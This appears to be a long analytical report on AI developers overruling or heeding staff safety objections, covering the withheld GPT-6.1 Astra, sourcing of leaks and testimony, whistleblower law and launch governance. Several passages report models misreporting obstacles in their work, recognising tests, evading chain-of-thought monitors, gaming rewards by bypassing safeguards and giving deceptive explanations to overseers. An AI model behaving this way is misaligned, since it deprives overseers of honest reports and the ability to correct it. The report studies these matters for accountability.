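Some of the pressure was against caution. President Trump had called fears that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax", according to CBS News, and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, dismissed warnings of extinction as "doomsday narratives". None of the reports suggests that a government told OpenAI to hold the model back.

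Delay looked more harmful to OpenAI in 2026 than in April 2025, when waiting would have hurt it very little. GPT-6.1 Astra was an upgrade to its flagship at a time of fierce competition with Anthropic. However, the pause in training had already disrupted OpenAI's plans, and the delay proved short. A replacement came out on 17 November, 17 to 47 days after the planned release, depending on the intended date in October. OpenAI could not have been sure in September that the delay would be so short, but it may have expected something similar.

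OpenAI also had other recent models to sell. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old, and the company had added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before. A spokesperson said others would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. On 7 October, OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the safety card for an update to both models. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* also lists a card for GPT-6.1 Terra, so the company did not hold back every 6.1 model.

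These alternatives do little to explain why the two decisions differed, because OpenAI could have kept the existing version of GPT-4o in April 2025. Better evidence and greater scrutiny are more plausible explanations, but both were present in 2026 and absent in 2025, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

### What changed in GPT-6.2 Astra

News organisations disagreed about whether OpenAI had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra or delayed it. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that OpenAI planned to investigate what had made the model worse while continuing to refine the underlying system. OpenAI then skipped version 6.1 and released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

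The new model was more capable than the one customers already had. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

OpenAI made less progress on the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the safety overview from the new system card, in which OpenAI wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those involving work by agents. But both "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". So GPT-6.2 Astra was probably about as good as GPT-6 Astra at staying within scope, but it was still worse at honest reporting in at least one respect.

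OpenAI seems to have been watching for this fault. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test called "Blocker Deception", where a blocker is an obstacle that holds up work. The GPT-6 Astra card, dated 3 September, listed "Coding Deception" instead, and the new name had appeared by 7 October. OpenAI may have written a new test after GPT-6.1 Astra's results, or only renamed the old one.

The overview compares the new models with GPT-6 Astra. Comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6.1 Astra would show whether OpenAI had fixed the problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that GPT-6 Astra omits a known obstacle from 4 per cent of its reports. The published sentence would then be true in both of these cases. In the first, GPT-6.1 Astra does so in 12 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra in 5 per cent, so OpenAI removed most of the fault before launching. In the second, both newer models do so in 6 per cent,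 so OpenAI withheld one model and released another that omits obstacles just as often.

OpenAI could defend the release even if reporting had improved only a little, because leaving an obstacle out of a report is usually less serious than concealing an unauthorised action. The company also expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and gave only a smaller group of approved users access to the version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests.

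In the same overview, OpenAI also acknowledged that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was in a test, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, since a model that recognises tests may behave better in them than it does elsewhere. This makes the matching scores less reassuring, though it doesn't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra exceeds its scope in ordinary use.

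### What one stopped launch proves

OpenAI stopped the launch of a flagship model because of the model's behaviour, even though it had already planned a release month and a strong competitor was close behind. The decision is a counterexample to the claim that commercial pressure always overrides such concerns at OpenAI.

One reading is that OpenAI's pre-launch safety process now works. The company tested the model for deception and breaches of scope before launch, and it acted on bad results even though the model had improved in a way that customers would have noticed. It could have launched the model with a warning about known limitations. OpenAI had written at the start of September that safety required "a willingness to slow down when those protections are not sufficient", and it stopped the release later that month.

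A more sceptical reading is that scrutiny had made it easier for OpenAI to stop the release. That week a cautious decision brought the company credit, while a launch followed by another incident could have been disastrous for it. If the same results had arrived when OpenAI was under less scrutiny, it might have released the model and listed the faults in its system card. Its release of GPT-6.2 Astra, which it acknowledged was worse at reporting obstacles, is only weak support for this reading, because the reporting fault may have been much milder by then and OpenAI was still under close scrutiny in November.

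The decision fits both readings, so it should not change anyone's opinion much. Suppose a company with a sound process would have stopped this launch 90 per cent of the time, and a company that stops launches only under scrutiny would have stopped it 80 per cent of the time that week. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now put the chance of a sound process at 53 per cent (0.9 ÷ 1.7). The same decision in a quiet month would have raised that chance to 82 per cent (0.9 ÷ 1.1) if the second company would have stopped only 20 per cent of such launches without scrutiny.

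Scrutiny may also have improved the process. OpenAI tightened its requirements after the Hugging Face attack, and it may keep them when public attention moves on. A launch stopped during a calmer period, or on the testers' judgement alone, would be much better evidence that the process has improved.

### The staff disagreement of November 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic may face a harder decision about their unreleased models. On 24 November Axios reported, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, that some staff at both companies doubt these models can be released safely. Exame (2026) summarises the report as saying that the models surpass every released system in mathematics, science and AI research but have become harder to control in internal tests, and some may never be released.

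The sources described two main worries, according to Daily Sabah. The first was that advanced models can learn during reinforcement learning to collect rewards by bypassing safeguards. The second was that models increasingly conceal their reasoning, and the most advanced ones reportedly give deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. GPT-6.1 Astra had similar faults, though OpenAI has not said they had the same causes.

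Business Today reports that some staff think the problems can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff are also discussing whether to keep future models for internal use or offer them only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. Some fear that executives will put profits ahead of safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic told Axios that it might slow down or hold back releases even at a commercial cost, and that it had delayed a recent model's pretraining, the first stage of training, to strengthen security. It also pointed out that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. Researchers quoted in the coverage agree. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were still in testing.

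Calls for caution have come from management as well as staff. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for limiting the advance of the most powerful systems until there were reliable ways to control them, though Exame notes that this did not commit the company to stopping. A few days earlier, OpenAI had cited the GPT-6.1 Astra decision as an example of its caution, describing it as a delay that gave the company more time to meet its safety criteria.

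It is hard to tell how widespread the doubts are. Daily Sabah writes of "many employees" and Business Today of "some". The two dozen people who know about the discussion are anonymous and may not all share the doubts. The accounts don't identify the models or the test results that caused concern.

No one has shown that safety objections were overridden in this case. Exame distinguishes the disputed models from GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI had released a week earlier. Neither company had announced a decision to launch the disputed models. If one of them does launch, showing an override will require evidence of which warnings reached the person who approved it and whether the faults had been fixed by then.

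## What leaks, lawsuits and testimony can establish

Outsiders rarely see a safety objection when someone raises it. They reconstruct it months or years later from sources such as a company's account, a leaked message or a former employee's memory. Each kind of source has typical gaps, and the people who provide it usually have something to gain. Bad launches also attract more attention than good ones, so even a set of accurate stories would misrepresent how often companies are wrong to overrule their staff.

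### What each kind of source can show

A company's post-mortem is most convincing where the company admits something against its own interest, as OpenAI did over the April 2025 GPT-4o update. The company has all the records, so it can report dates and test results accurately, but it can also leave out whatever it likes. It benefits from describing a faulty procedure that it has since corrected, because readers then pay less attention to which executive made the decision.

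A message written before a launch is better evidence of what its author thought than anything the author says afterwards, because nobody yet knew how the launch would turn out. It is much weaker evidence about other people. The Meta employee's message about parental controls, for example, is better evidence of the managers' refusal than of Mark Zuckerberg's part in it. Leaked messages also tend to be missing the rest of the conversation. If a colleague later replied that the fault was fixed, the person leaking the complaint has little reason to include the reply. Sometimes readers get only a reporter's paraphrase, as with the emails about monitoring that Frenkel and colleagues viewed.

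Anonymous interviews can cover things that nobody wrote down, but readers have to trust the reporter to have checked whether the sources witnessed the events and whether they had a grudge. A reply from a named person can change the story considerably, as happened with Google's chatbot Bard. Bloomberg reported in April 2023, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the head of a Google review team had overruled her own staff's written evaluation that Bard was not ready and could cause harm. She replied that she had added to the list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch. Both accounts include a written warning and a launch, but in hers the senior leaders made the decision. If she is right, it matters whether they read the reviewers' conclusion or a milder version of it.

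A resignation statement shows that someone cared enough to leave and say so, but it rarely identifies a particular decision. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, wrote in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He posted this four days after the first launch of GPT-4o but didn't mention that launch or any other. People who resign may also want to justify their choice or impress a new employer. Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, later that month.

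Sworn testimony is useful because lying under oath is a crime and lawyers for both sides can question the witness. In a deposition, the witness answers their questions before the trial, and a court may later play the recording. Witnesses are more careful under oath, but their testimony can still be hearsay. Under questioning, Ilya Sutskever confirmed that his evidence about GPT-4 Turbo came from Mira Murati, so it could not corroborate her account.

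Specific testimony is also easier to check than a general impression. According to Khaleej Times, Murati said she was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". No single record could confirm or refute that. Her claim about the lawyers and GPT-4 Turbo could be checked because Jason Kwon could testify about what he told Altman.

Journalists often state testimony more strongly than the witness did. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, relayed a report by The Verge and wrote that Altman had "incorrectly told" Murati that the lawyers had cleared the model. The article also includes Murati's answer, which was that she did not believe he had been telling the truth. The difference is small, but Harrison Dupré's wording presents Murati's belief as an established fact.

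### Allegations, exhibits and findings

News reports about lawsuits often say that "court documents show" something, a phrase that can describe three very different kinds of evidence.

A complaint is the document that starts a lawsuit. The plaintiff's lawyers write it to win, usually before they have seen the other side's records, and they may include claims they reasonably expect to prove later. The Raine family's claim that Altman "personally overruled" staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o is an allegation of this kind.

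An exhibit is evidence that a lawyer puts before the court. Many exhibits come from discovery, when each side must hand over relevant records. The emails from Meta's safety staff became public this way. The side that files an exhibit also argues what it shows, so readers can accept that Ravi Sinha sent an email without accepting the state's description of how Zuckerberg responded.

A finding is a decision by a judge or jury about what happened, made after both sides have presented evidence. In most civil cases, it means only that the fact is more likely than not to be true. Courts also decide only the facts they need to resolve the case. Judge Bryan Biedscheid, for example, made findings about Meta's chatbots without deciding who had rejected the staff's advice. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reported that a $150 billion claim had failed. The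 jury decided only that Musk had sued too late, although a reader could take the headline to mean that it disbelieved Murati.

### The evidence for each case

The table grades the main claims in each case. "Admitted" means the company has acknowledged the fact, and "sworn" means a witness has stated it under oath. "Documented" means a court or reporters have seen a record from the time. "Reported" means the claim depends on journalists' sources, and "alleged" means a party to a lawsuit has made the claim without publishing a document or first-hand account to support it. The grades are not a strict ranking, since an email from the time can be better evidence than sworn testimony from memory.

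| Case and date | Objector | Form of the warning | Best source | Company's reply | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | OpenAI staff, unnamed | Advice against the test; a required review was also missing | Rosie Campbell's testimony | Microsoft denied using GPT-4, then confirmed it | Test: admitted. Missing review: sworn. Advice: reported |
| Bing chatbot, early 2023 | OpenAI, no individual named | Warning to Microsoft | Wall Street Journal | Microsoft said it had prepared carefully | Reported |
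| Bard, March 2023 | Google reviewers | Written risk evaluation | Bloomberg | Team's head said senior leaders approved a limited launch | Reported |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Mira Murati | Checked a claim that no review was needed | Her deposition | OpenAI's lawyers suggested that a review may have taken place | Altman's claim to her: sworn. Release without review: alleged |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Safety staff, unnamed | Complaints about rushed tests; alleged request for more time | Washington Post; Raine complaint | "Didn't cut corners" | Rushed tests: reported. Altman's refusal: alleged |
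| Meta companions, early 2024 | Ravi Sinha, Antigone Davis, Nick Clegg and others | Emails and messages | Court filing | State was "cherry-picking" | Warnings: documented. Zuckerberg's refusal: alleged, with second-hand messages |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Expert testers | Remarks that the model felt off | OpenAI's post-mortem | Launch was "the wrong call"; nobody had flagged sycophancy | Doubts: admitted. Specific warning: reported |
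| Adult mode, by January 2026 | Ryan Beiermeister | Opposition to the plan; form unknown | Wall Street Journal | Her dismissal was unrelated | Reported |
| OpenAI's model tests, 2026 | Two employees | Emails to executives | Frenkel and colleagues | "A need to move faster" on security | Warning: documented. Lack of action: reported |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Safety researchers | Test results; perhaps also objections | OpenAI's confirmation | Model "didn't quite meet the bar" | Findings: admitted. Objections: reported |

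No court has found that a company overrode an objection in any of these cases. The evidence for a warning is often better than the evidence for how the company responded, because objectors have reason to write down their warnings and keep copies, while an executive can reject them verbally in a meeting. The April 2025 update is the exception, since OpenAI admitted both the doubts and its decision to go ahead despite them.

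### Why known cases look worse than typical ones

The public learned of most of these objections only after something had gone wrong, or looked as if it might, so these cases don't show that launches usually go wrong when staff object.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of companies makes 200 launches. Staff object to 50, and 5 of those go badly, so the true rate of bad outcomes after an objection is 10 per cent. Suppose also that the public learns of the objection in 80 per cent of those 5 launches, because victims sue and reporters investigate, but in only 5 per cent of the other 45.

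- Known objections to bad launches: 0.80 × 5 = 4
- Known objections to good launches: 0.05 × 45 = 2.25

The public sees about six cases, four of which went badly. The apparent rate of bad outcomes is therefore 64 per cent (4 ÷ 6.25), more than six times the true rate, even though every story is accurate.

The error depends on how much more likely a bad launch is to expose an objection. Here it is 16 times as likely (80 ÷ 5), which turns true odds of 1 to 9 into apparent odds of 16 to 9. If the public learned of 20 per cent of objections to good launches rather than 5, it would see 13 cases, and the apparent rate would fall to 31 per cent. Nobody knows the real ratio for AI launches, so the known cases can't be corrected in this way.

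The 150 launches without an objection matter too. If 15 of them went badly, their rate would also be 10 per cent, and a manager could learn nothing about the risk from an objection. If only 3 did, their rate would be 2 per cent, and a launch with an objection would be five times as likely to go badly. The public sees the same six cases either way. Even a true rate of 10 per cent doesn't show that managers were right to go ahead in the other cases, since one disaster in ten may be far too many.

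Disputes, as well as harm, can expose an objection. The Indian test and GPT-4 Turbo caused no known disaster, but both came up in the dispute over Altman's dismissal and then in Musk's lawsuit. Axios described how Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Helen Toner to attack Altman's credibility, while Altman testified that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI to pass to his children. Such disputes bring out records that other companies never have to disclose. Six of the ten cases in the table concern OpenAI's own products or tests. OpenAI may overrule its staff more often than its competitors do, or it may just have faced more legal opponents.

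### Hindsight

A warning looks clearer after a launch has gone badly than it did at the time. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this effect in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and about three-quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify it. A second group learned that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had followed, and most of them judged the city negligent. Instructions warning about hindsight made no difference.

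Hindsight also affects witnesses' memories. For *I Knew It Would Happen* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had students estimate the chances of various outcomes before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. When later asked to recall their estimates, most students remembered them as higher than they were for events they believed had happened. The same effect could explain some of the difference between OpenAI's and the New York Times' versions of the testers' warning about GPT-4o.

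This is a good reason to prefer records from before the launch and to ask exactly what the objector predicted. Events can confirm a specific prediction such as "It may insult users who compare it to a robot", while "I have a bad feeling about this" fits almost any later failure. Hindsight can also favor the company. Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India looks safer now than anyone could have known it to be in 2022, because people have since used the model for years.

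### What insiders may disclose

What the public learns also depends on what employees can say without losing money or their jobs. Until 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to promise never to criticise it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, risking nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. After press coverage, OpenAI told former employees in a memo, which CNBC reported in May 2024, that it would not cancel their vested equity and that it was releasing them from the promise unless it was mutual. So the silence of people who left before then is poor evidence that they had no concerns.

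Confidentiality is a separate obligation, so a former employee may be free to call a launch reckless but not to reveal the test results that would prove it. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They added that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

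A court can compel a company to produce records that its employees are not allowed to reveal. But the judge can issue a protective order, which restricts who may read the records and how those people may use them. The lawyers on both sides may know the answer to a question that the public is still debating. Records usually become public only when a lawyer files them openly or uses them at trial, and a settlement can end the case before that happens.

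California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, prohibits retaliation against some employees who report serious dangers. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group it protects. The final text covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, the danger they report must also be catastrophic, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Sinha's objection to romantic under-18 characters would fall well below that threshold.

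SB 53 also protects those employees when they report a violation of the law. The law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so an employee who reports that the company skipped a review required by its framework may be better protected than one who reports a dangerous product.

The EU's AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors and former employees as well as current staff, and allows them to go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. An employer that dismisses someone who has made a protected report must prove that it had another reason. That rule would help in a dispute like Beiermeister's, where Sayidali and colleagues observe that it is almost impossible for an outsider to prove retaliation. But the directive protects reports of breaches of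 EU law, and opposing an erotic chatbot in a product meeting would probably not count as such a report.

The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues proposed one in the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which the Senate referred to committee that May. The bill would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company has broken no law. The Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) cites the "chilling effect" of restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements as a reason for the bill. The two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring might qualify for protection under the bill if they took their concern to the government. Sayidali and colleagues think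 it is unclear whether current law would protect someone in that position.

Campaigners mostly like the bill. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* that the bill already meets most of the requirements for a strong law, though they want changes to its scope, penalties, remedies and reporting channels. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch worked on both assessments, so the two are not independent.

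The Act was still pending in Congress on 5 November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, Grassley and Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the Act by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block.

A House draft, the Great American AI Act, also included whistleblower protections (Mondaq, *Congress Takes Aim At AI*). Its sponsors later split it into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the frontier safety bill would bring California's, New York's and Illinois's laws on the subject under federal control, so it could also affect SB 53. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections (Lau, Frame et al., 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).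 Any bill that Congress has not passed when the new members take office in January lapses, and its supporters must reintroduce it.

### Records that would settle the disputes

A few existing records could resolve much of the disagreement about individual cases:

- The Deployment Safety Board's dated files would show when it reviewed GPT-4, whether it reviewed GPT-4 Turbo, and which features it approved.
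- Kwon's messages to Altman and Murati would show what the lawyers had said about GPT-4 Turbo.
- Any written requests for more time to test GPT-4o in May 2024, with the replies, would support or undermine the claim that Altman refused.
- The testers' notes from April 2025 would show whether anyone had used the word "sycophantic" before the launch.
- Minutes from Meta's generative AI group might show who refused parental controls, and why.

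Companies could publish some of these with names removed, and courts could order others.

None of this would solve the selection problem, because that would take information about the launches that nobody sues over. Each developer would have to publish how many launches it made, how many drew an objection, how many it stopped or changed as a result, and how the rest turned out. A company that counted only written objections would give its managers a reason to discourage people from writing them. It could avoid this by asking every reviewer to record, before every launch, whether they objected. An outside auditor could then compare the published totals with those records.

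## Who could have stopped each launch

At most of these companies, a few executives had the power to act on safety warnings, and the written rules either did not cover the dispute or did not yet exist.

### What OpenAI's rules allow

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) only advises on launches, but it makes the final decision on whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. This matters because a model outside the framework may never reach the SAG. But someone first has to notice that coverage is unclear and raise it with the group, which a product team in a hurry may not do.

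OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decision and reasoning, but the framework doesn't require a record of which members disagreed or why. The chair makes any final decision the group needs. If three of eight members thought a model was unsafe, the chief executive could receive a recommendation to launch that omits their objections.

The procedure for reporting breaches doesn't help someone who accepts that OpenAI followed every step but thinks the decision was wrong. The framework gives that person no right of appeal and has nothing like NASA's procedure for sending a recorded disagreement to a higher level.

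OpenAI also reserves the right to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. A competitor's launch could therefore lead OpenAI to drop a safeguard requirement that an objector was relying on.

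Most of the harms in the known cases fall outside the framework. In the version dated 15 April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and said it would address it through other policies and research, including research on emotional well-being. Nine days later it began releasing the GPT-4o update that flattered its users. The change had removed the category closest to the problem from the SAG's work, though a review under that category might not have caught the flattery, which is a different fault from persuasion.

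### The committee that can delay a release

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of OpenAI's board comes closest to having a veto. In September 2024 OpenAI gave it the power to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman*. Altman left the committee at the same time. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and the other three members also sit on OpenAI's board.

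Descriptions of this power vary. The 2025 framework lets the committee review decisions but gives the board the power to reverse them. In an Associated Press interview that appeared in The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, Kolter said the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". A request is weaker than an order unless everyone understands that management will comply. Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

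The attorneys general of California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a key part of the agreements that allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025. OpenAI promised to put safety decisions before financial considerations. Kolter can attend every meeting of the for-profit company's board, though he is not a member. He said the agreements largely confirmed authority the committee already had.

In the interview, Kolter said the committee dealt with the whole range of safety issues in widely used AI systems. In principle, then, it could have stopped the GPT-4o update in April 2025. But Engadget describes the committee's oversight as covering "major model releases", and OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle. No published account suggests that anyone told the committee about the testers' doubts.

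The SSC did not exist during the disputes over GPT-4 or when OpenAI first launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Only the full board could have reversed Altman's decisions then.

### How OpenAI's rules changed in 2026

The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 gave a role to a second group of directors, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for overseeing severe risks for EU purposes. That board and the SSC receive any important change to the framework.

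By August OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which still set out who approves a launch. The company said much of the original dated from December 2023 and no longer suited systems that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

If a model reaches the "Critical" level, the 2025 version of the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at that level and described the required safeguards in an announcement. It began the release two days later. OpenAI may have met the rule's wording, but it set the standard for a model it was already preparing to release. It had also expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it appears not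 to have published a new version by late November.

OpenAI also reorganised its safety staff. Their leader, Johannes Heidecke, resigned in July and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis, according to *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. The safety department now answers to Amelia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that this would give safety engineers an earlier say in model development and launch decisions. An earlier say would help because early objections are easier to act on. But Glaese is also responsible for research, which safety objections can delay.

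Glaese does seem to have the authority to stop research work, which the SAG lacks. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported that she said in August that until training runs met the new requirements, "people are unable to proceed with their workloads".

The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, but Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI preparedness team* that both sides agree senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for particular risks, such as biological and cyber risks. OpenAI says these staff all report to Jain.

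Constantin, who published the article before asking OpenAI for comment, argues that no single team now sees all the risks of a launch. Jain or the SAG may. But an expert on biological risk can object to the information a model can give about viruses without having a view on the launch as a whole, so fewer people are in a position to combine several moderate worries into one serious objection.

OpenAI said in November that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG. This is looser than the 2025 framework, which makes the SAG responsible for reviewing every launch within its scope. The wording may be looser only because the statement also covers a model's move from research to employee use, and the SAG need not review every such move. Or OpenAI may now treat SAG review as optional before launches too.

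The difference could matter under California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. Skipping a review may break that law if the framework promises one, but it doesn't violate a framework that says only that a review may take place.

### Anthropic, Meta and xAI

Under the 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final launch decision together. They reported it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. Staff could report suspected breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously, and the officer had to tell the board about serious ones.

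The officer's duties included approving launches, which was closer to a veto than any power the SAG has. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so its current rules may differ.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 left approval to a leadership team. It dealt with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons, so it would not have covered companion chatbots even if Meta had adopted it a year earlier. xAI's framework of August 2025 makes "risk owners" responsible for reducing particular dangers, which is a different job from approving a launch.

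### Where each objection failed

The table lists who could have stopped each launch and what happened to the objection. The words "reportedly" and "allegedly" mark claims with weaker evidence.

| Case | Who could have stopped it | What happened to the objection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Microsoft's managers; perhaps the Deployment Safety Board | Microsoft started without the board's clearance |
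| Bing chatbot, 2023 | Microsoft's managers | Microsoft reportedly received OpenAI's warning and launched anyway |
| Bard, 2023 | Google's senior leaders | The head of the review team reportedly overruled her staff's evaluation; she said she added risks and passed it on |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Altman; perhaps the Deployment Safety Board | Murati testified that Altman told her the model could skip the review |
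| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Altman; the board | Staff reportedly had one week for some tests; Altman allegedly refused more time |
| Meta companions, 2024 | Generative AI managers; Zuckerberg | Managers reportedly refused parental controls and cited Zuckerberg's decision |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Unnamed OpenAI managers; in principle the SSC | User ratings outweighed the testers' doubts |
| Adult mode, by January 2026 | Altman | He defended the plan, which OpenAI had not launched by February |
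| OpenAI's model tests, 2026 | Unnamed executives | Executives reportedly replied that the release date required fast testing |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Probably the chief executive or a delegate | OpenAI withheld the model |

As far as anyone knows, none of the objectors could have stopped a launch alone, though several, such as Murati at OpenAI and Clegg at Meta, were senior enough to have access to the people who decided.

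The published accounts also don't describe anyone taking an objection to the directors in time for them to stop a launch. Sutskever's memo about GPT-4 Turbo reached three directors, but as part of a case for dismissing Altman. Objectors may have had good reasons not to bypass their managers, including the fear of losing their jobs. As a result, the board, which was the only body that could overrule a chief executive, had no known part in most of these decisions.

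The objections failed at different points, and each point needs a different remedy. In India, a technical barrier would have kept the model from users until the safety board had approved it. At Google, senior leaders could have received the reviewers' original text along with any changes. For the GPT-4o update, OpenAI needed a rule on what to do when testers and ratings disagree. The two employees who warned about monitoring needed an answer from somebody who wasn't responsible for the release date. Only a board or an outside authority can help when the chief executive refuses.

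A veto for safety reviewers would therefore do less than it might seem. Suppose that a sound objection has to pass four stages, with an 80 per cent chance at each:

1. The review takes place.
2. The reviewers' superior passes on their warning unchanged.
3. The decision-maker gives it more weight than favourable user data.
4. The decision-maker accepts a delay.

An objection that had to pass four stages, with an 80 per cent chance at each, would succeed 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). If the head of the review team had a veto, the last two stages would disappear and the figure would rise to 64 per cent (0.8²). The other 36 per cent would still fail, because either the review never took place or the head of the team disagreed with the reviewers.

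The SAG's narrow scope would also limit what a veto could do. Of the OpenAI cases since 2024 in which the launch or test went ahead, the group was clearly involved in only one, the first launch of GPT-4o. It would not normally have reviewed the April 2025 update, and the 2026 model tests were not launches. A veto over launches might have given the testers more time in May 2024, but only if the group had wanted to use it.

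### What embedded evaluators can do

After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee. Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September 2026. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The published terms do not give any of the four the power to stop a launch.

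thezvi sets out what each organisation will do:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
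- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Many safety researchers objected that this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She added that "nobody has access to internal Slack", where staff discuss their work. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

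This restriction could hide the kind of dispute that outsiders most need to hear about. Suppose the two employees who warned about monitoring had taken their concern to Apollo but were not on the approved list. Apollo would have had to involve OpenAI before discussing it with them, and the employees might well have decided to say nothing. If they had talked, Apollo could have published what they said only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm such a claim, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

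OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, called their access "deep". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but METR's terms support part of the criticism, since OpenAI acknowledged that they are narrower than METR had proposed.

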